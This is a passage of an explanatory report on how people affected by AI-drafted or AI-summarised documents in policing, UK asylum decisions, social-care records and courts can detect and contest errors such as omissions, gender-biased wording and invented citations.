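### What the notice, the draft and the recording can each show

Fenzel wanted to know which allegations the AI had written. Comparing the report with a saved first draft could have shown most of this in a few minutes, because software can highlight every difference between two texts. The recording can be used to check whether the allegations are true. The table compares what the draft and the recording can show about five faults that a report might contain.

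| Fault in the signed report | Notice | Saved first draft | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model placed an absent officer at the scene, and the signing officer missed it | Suggests a possible cause | Shows that the model wrote it | May show who was there |
| The officer added a false threat | May cast suspicion on the model instead | Shows that the model did not write it | Contradicts it, if the camera caught the exchange |
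| The model left out the suspect's explanation | No help | No help | Contains it |
| The officer deleted the suspect's explanation from the draft | No help | Shows the deletion | Contains it |
| The officer claimed to smell alcohol but had not mentioned it aloud | No help | Shows that the officer added it | No help |

No one can tell from the draft alone what the model left out, but a suspect who remembers giving an explanation can ask his lawyer to look for it in the recording.

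The AI draft is useful to the defence even when the officer barely changed it. If he signed a 900-word narrative after changing two words, the defence can ask what he did to check the rest, and whether "into his waistband" came from his memory or from the model. He may have a good answer, since an accurate draft needs few changes. A notice alone lets the lawyer ask only whether he used AI, and he can reply that he reviewed the report and stands by it.

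The recording is the strongest evidence, but it also takes the most time to use. A defence lawyer with dozens of clients can't watch every minute of footage, and police sometimes fail to switch on their cameras. AI drafting tools might mean footage is checked less, if prosecutors stop watching it because they assume that a report based on the recording must agree with it. Linking each sentence of the report to the moment in the audio behind it would make checking much faster and would expose sentences with no source. California requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but not the moment each sentence is based on.

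The notice is useful mainly because a lawyer who reads it learns that an AI draft exists and is worth requesting. California's vague sentence is good enough for this, as long as the lawyer gets the draft before the client has to answer a plea offer. In Utah, the same notice would instead lead the lawyer to a certificate of accuracy signed by the officer whose checking is in doubt.

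## AI summaries and drafts in asylum, social care and the courts

Defence lawyers can ask the police for a saved draft, but asylum claimants and older people who need care at home may not know that a draft exists. In court, the person using the model may be the judge. In each setting, it matters what the model does, what the affected person learns about it, what errors people have found, and whether anyone could contest them.

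### Asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, uses AI summaries much like Oakes's. An official interviews the claimant, and a decision-maker works from the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026 all asylum caseworkers have had access to the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which summarises the transcript with a model that Open Rights Group identifies as GPT-4o. Since July 2025 they have also had access to Asylum Policy Search, a chatbot that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in a claimant's country.

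The ministry tested both tools in small pilots in 2024. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or left information out. Decision-makers using the remaining summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. The policy search saved a further 37 minutes per case.

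After the first phase of the pilot, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Of those, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in it. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result.

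The Home Office found no sign of harm. Quality assessors who reviewed a sample of decisions upheld a similar proportion of those made with and without the tool, and they did not attribute any of the failures to it. None of the decision-makers interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision. This is encouraging, but specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the pilot tested decisions made with vetted summaries. The interviews are weaker evidence, because most people in the autocomplete experiments did not notice that their assistant's suggestions were one-sided.

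The specialists no longer vet every summary. Illingworth reports, from a response to a freedom of information request, that they had checked 203 since the rollout and failed 45, or 22%. That is more than twice the pilot's rate, although the new test is more lenient about omissions. In the pilot, missing information was reason enough to withdraw a summary. Now a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores low for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on that cannot fail it. Oakes's summary might have lost marks for the invented tablets, but without them it could have passed despite the missing wall.

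Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, estimates that 0.3% of summaries were checked between April and July. The Home Office has not said how many it produced, but Illingworth estimates about 70,000, based on the ministry's average of 17,515 cases a month. If the 203 checked summaries were representative, roughly 15,000 faulty ones would have reached decision-makers in four months. The inbox where caseworkers can report problems received seven messages in the same length of time.

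Ministers reply that caseworkers still have to read all the evidence. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only if it replaces some of that reading. A summary could also help caseworkers read carefully in less time by showing them what to look for. But it would steer them towards the points it contains, and the only mandatory quality check does not cover the summaries.

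Staff turnover makes it less likely that a decision-maker will notice an omission. An inspection of asylum casework found that 882 decision-makers had left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Those who left had typically stayed for about 11 months. New staff probably gain the most from summaries, but have seen too few cases to know what summaries usually leave out.

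Anna Turley, the minister responsible, wrote in August 2026 that asylum claimants "are not specifically told" about the Home Office's use of AI. The public register of government algorithms listed neither of the Home Office's tools, though the courts and prosecution services had registered their own summarisers. The Home Office says it is completing its records retrospectively. It has not published the prompt or its assessments of the tools' effects on equality.

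A refused claimant can appeal, and an appeal judge can look at the interview record. But a claimant who has never seen the summary cannot point to an error in it or show that it misled the decision-maker. The legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 found the tools likely to be unlawful, partly because applicants may be unable to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. EIN reports that the lawyers think their findings could help people challenge decisions. The opinion is not a ruling, and the campaign group that commissioned it wants the tools suspended.

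The borders inspector may look into the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, and had already found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". An inspector can ask for any summary and compare it with the transcript, even if the claimant does not suspect a problem.

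The Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's claim based on a July 2021 policy note (CPIN) that supposedly showed Morocco could protect women in her position. The Upper Tribunal judge hearing her immigration appeal could not find the note, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it existed. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, he concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". He thought the refusal letter read like AI output, but that was his inference, not an admission by the Home Office.

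Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* that a Canadian Federal Court judge found a false citation had undermined a decision about a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. Finding the error didn't require knowing about AI, because anyone who tried to open the cited note would have found it missing. A court can correct such a mistake without settling whether a person or a model made it. But when a sentence is missing from an interview summary, there is no reference to look up.

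### Summaries of care records

Councils rely on social workers' case notes when they decide who gets help. More than half of England's local authorities use large language models to support social workers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*.

In research published in 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers about AI tools that transcribe and summarise conversations. The social workers valued the time saved, but one described a summary that wrongly indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts. A social worker who was present at the conversation can spot such an error. If she misses it, a colleague who opens the file a year later has little reason to doubt it, and the client probably doesn't know it is there.

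Other errors can't be spotted even by someone who was in the room. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made copies that changed only the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. Any consistent difference between the summaries of the two versions therefore had to come from the model's response to gender.

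Gemma's summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men. They more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. In one pair of summaries, quoted in eWeek's *Study: AI Downplays Women's Health Issues*, the man had "a complex medical history" and the woman with identical abilities was "living in a townhouse". BART and T5 showed smaller differences. Llama 3 showed none on any of Rickman's measures, so the bias is avoidable.

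An AI label on the woman's summary would not have revealed the problem. The summary contains nothing false, since she does live in a townhouse. A reader could see the problem only by comparing it with a summary of the same notes with "he" in place of "she", and nobody generates that second summary outside an experiment.

A woman can learn little from her own file about whether a model described her differently because of her gender. Suppose a model summarises the records of 100 women and calls 20 of their histories "complex". When an auditor changes "she" to "he" in the notes and runs the model again, it uses the word for the same 20 and for ten others. Each of the 80 women whose original summaries lacked the word has a one-in-eight chance of being among those ten, and neither she nor her social worker can tell from her file whether she is. The auditor, who has all 200 summaries, can see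 that ten changed in the same direction. If gender made no difference, so that each change was equally likely to go either way, that would happen by chance only about once in 500 audits. Real models also vary from one run to the next, so some changes would go the other way and the auditor would need more records.

Swapping the gender in a record and summarising both versions isolates the effect of gender, whereas real summaries of men and women may differ because their needs do. A council could run this test on software before buying it and again after each update. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* quotes Rickman's call for all such systems to be transparent, rigorously tested for bias and subject to robust legal oversight.

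A label might help indirectly if it named the model. A charity that knew a council used Gemma could ask whether anyone had tested it for gender bias. If the label mentioned only "AI tools", the charity would not know which research applied. But Rickman compared texts, not care decisions, so his study does not show that any woman received less help. Councils may also use other models or later versions.

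Showing the woman her summary would still do her some good. She could point out that it omits her heart condition and the stairs, and under data protection law she can have incomplete information about her completed. She would take the gap for an ordinary oversight, but her file would be more complete. If the council also counted such corrections by gender, it might notice the pattern without running an experiment.

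### A British judge who explained how he used AI

Judges have more freedom than caseworkers to say how they reached a decision. Judge Christopher McNall used that freedom in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal case covering eleven tax appeals worth about £15 million. The taxpayers had asked the tribunal to make HMRC, Britain's tax authority, hand over more documents. He granted part of the request in August and explained at the end of his decision that he had used AI to produce it.

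The judge had used AI mainly to summarise the documents. Judges have a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat for such work. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He thought the application before him suited this approach because both sides had argued in writing. He had heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He also noted that judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work.

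His explanation is more specific than any label discussed so far, but the parties were protected mostly by their position. They had written the arguments that the model summarised, and the published decision sets out what each side asked for and why. If a summary had dropped one of HMRC's objections, HMRC's lawyers could have seen this from the decision and sought permission to appeal within 56 days. From the explanation, they also knew where else to look. Without it, they would still have had the decision and the right to seek an appeal, whereas Oakes had a letter that quoted a single sentence.

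Outsiders cannot confirm that McNall checked the summaries as he says, because he did not publish them. This matters less than it would in the benefits office, because a party who finds its argument missing from the decision has grounds to complain whether the judge or the model left it out.

In another case, a model's summary helped the affected people directly. *AI in the family courts*, by a family lawyer who blogs as julia507, describes a 2026 judgment, *Re B*, about an eight-month-old child with a fractured skull. The parents had learning difficulties and could not easily follow a standard judgment, so Judge Hesford used a secure tool built on Copilot to summarise her judgment in short, plain points, and disclosed this. Every advocate in the case found the summaries very useful.

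This worked largely because the judge had already decided the case and written her reasons, so a mistake in the summary could not change the outcome. It could still have misled the parents, but lawyers in the case could compare the summary with the full judgment. The summary also helped people understand the decision, which they have to do before they can contest it and which a notice of AI use often fails to help with. Oakes's office could use the same software to explain its refusal instead of preparing it.

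Explaining AI use is harder when nobody has kept a record. julia507 reports that a witness in another 2026 family case, *M v F*, prepared a statement with AI's help. Lawyers questioned the witness at length about how AI had been used, but the judge was still not entirely clear afterwards. Knowing about the AI use and cross-examining the witness did not enable the court to establish where the words had come from. The judge was reportedly cautious about how much weight to give the statement.

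### Two American orders that judges withdrew

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings that contained misquotations and references to parties who were not in the cases, according to FedScoop. Neither ruling mentioned AI. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges admitted in October that AI use had led to the errors, after questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

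In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that stops someone from acting until the court can hear the case. Wingate (2025) explains in his letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from public filings. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a citation check, but somebody posted an early version before these reviews. The defendants pointed out errors in the order, and the court replaced it three days after issuing it.

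PYMNTS reports that an intern in the chambers of Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT to research a securities case without approval and without telling anyone. The judge issued the opinion on 30 June and withdrew it on 23 July, the day after a defence lawyer wrote to him about errors in it.

Lawyers on the losing side found the errors in about three days in one case and about three weeks in the other, without a notice of AI use. A motivated opponent could look up the quotations, as with lawyers' written arguments. A label might have made the lawyers look sooner, but it would have helped the judges most. In New Jersey, the intern had kept the AI use from his or her own chambers. If the intern had disclosed it, the judge would have had a reason to check the research before signing, whereas the parties could only ask him to undo a ruling he had already issued.

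Wingate also took the faulty order off the public record because he feared that people without lawyers might cite it. He had earlier described its mistakes as "clerical". The court has kept a copy and a party attached another to a motion, so outsiders can still check whether that description was fair. They could not have done so if the only copy had been in the judge's office.

Both judges have changed their rules. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must independently review every draft, and staff must print and attach each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database. Particle News' *Judges acknowledge AI-driven errors in court orders after Grassley inquiry* says that Neals adopted a written ban on AI use by clerks and interns and added more layers of review. Neither change requires telling the parties about AI use. The ban removes a source of error if staff obey it, but it gives anyone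 who uses AI anyway a reason not to disclose it, as does King County's ban on AI-written police narratives.

Attaching the cited cases is the more promising idea because it puts the source in front of the reviewer, as linking each sentence of a police report to the audio does. If the sentence about the shop had had a similar link, Oakes's caseworker would probably have seen the mention of the wall a line or two away. Links would help less with a need the summary omits, since there would be no sentence to link to the passage.

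British judges work under guidance that the senior judiciary updated in October 2025. According to julia507, it permits AI for administrative and preparatory work, including summarising, but leaves the judge responsible for the substance. The courts are firmer with lawyers. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a 2026 case about invented citations, the Upper Tribunal said it could not spare its limited resources for dealing with representatives who put false information before it. The missing Moroccan policy note is the same kind of problem, but it was in a government letter, and the claimant had to appeal before a judge looked for it.

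### Who noticed the errors

| Error | Who noticed it | Did the affected person know about the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in 45 asylum summaries | Home Office specialists, in a sample | No |
| A policy note that did not exist | The appeal judge | No, and the judge could only infer it |
| Milder descriptions of women's needs | A researcher comparing paired summaries | Does not apply, because the summaries were for research |
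| Errors in the Mississippi order | The defendants' lawyers | Not from the court |
| Errors in the New Jersey opinion | The defendants' lawyers | Not from the court |

No one discovered these errors because of a notice of AI use. Hardly anyone in these cases received a notice, so the cases don't prove that notices are useless. But the best-known errors are also poor evidence for notices, even though people often cite such cases in support of them.

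The reported cases also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October. Such a count rises when AI makes more mistakes, but also when judges and opponents look harder, and nobody knows how many documents involved AI without causing trouble. The count also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Suppose people notice and report half of all false citations but only one in 100 harmful omissions. If 98 of 100 reported cases were false citations and two were omissions, the true totals would be 196 false citations and 200 omissions.

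Cases where AI helped are under-reported for a different reason. A tribunal does not need to rule on a summary that nobody disputes, and McNall's and Hesford's summaries are known only because the judges chose to mention them. Their cases show that a careful judge can use a summary without apparent harm, but not how often judges are careful.

The Home Office's 203 checks and Rickman's experiment give a better idea of how common errors are, because they didn't depend on anyone complaining. The Home Office's sample would be more useful if its checkers had to fail summaries that left out the most important facts, and if it said how it chose the 203 summaries and how many it had produced in total.

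People outside an institution can sometimes spot a pattern too. A Mr Elsbury noticed that HMRC's letters refusing tax relief for research were very alike, and in December 2023 he asked whether AI was involved. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it, arguing that the answer could help fraudulent claimants. According to Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, a tribunal ruled in 2025 that the public interest in transparency outweighed that risk, and ordered HMRC to say whether it had used AI and, if so, when. If HMRC had used AI, claimants could check whether their own refusal dated from that period, but they would still have to compare the letter with what they had sent to find any mistake.
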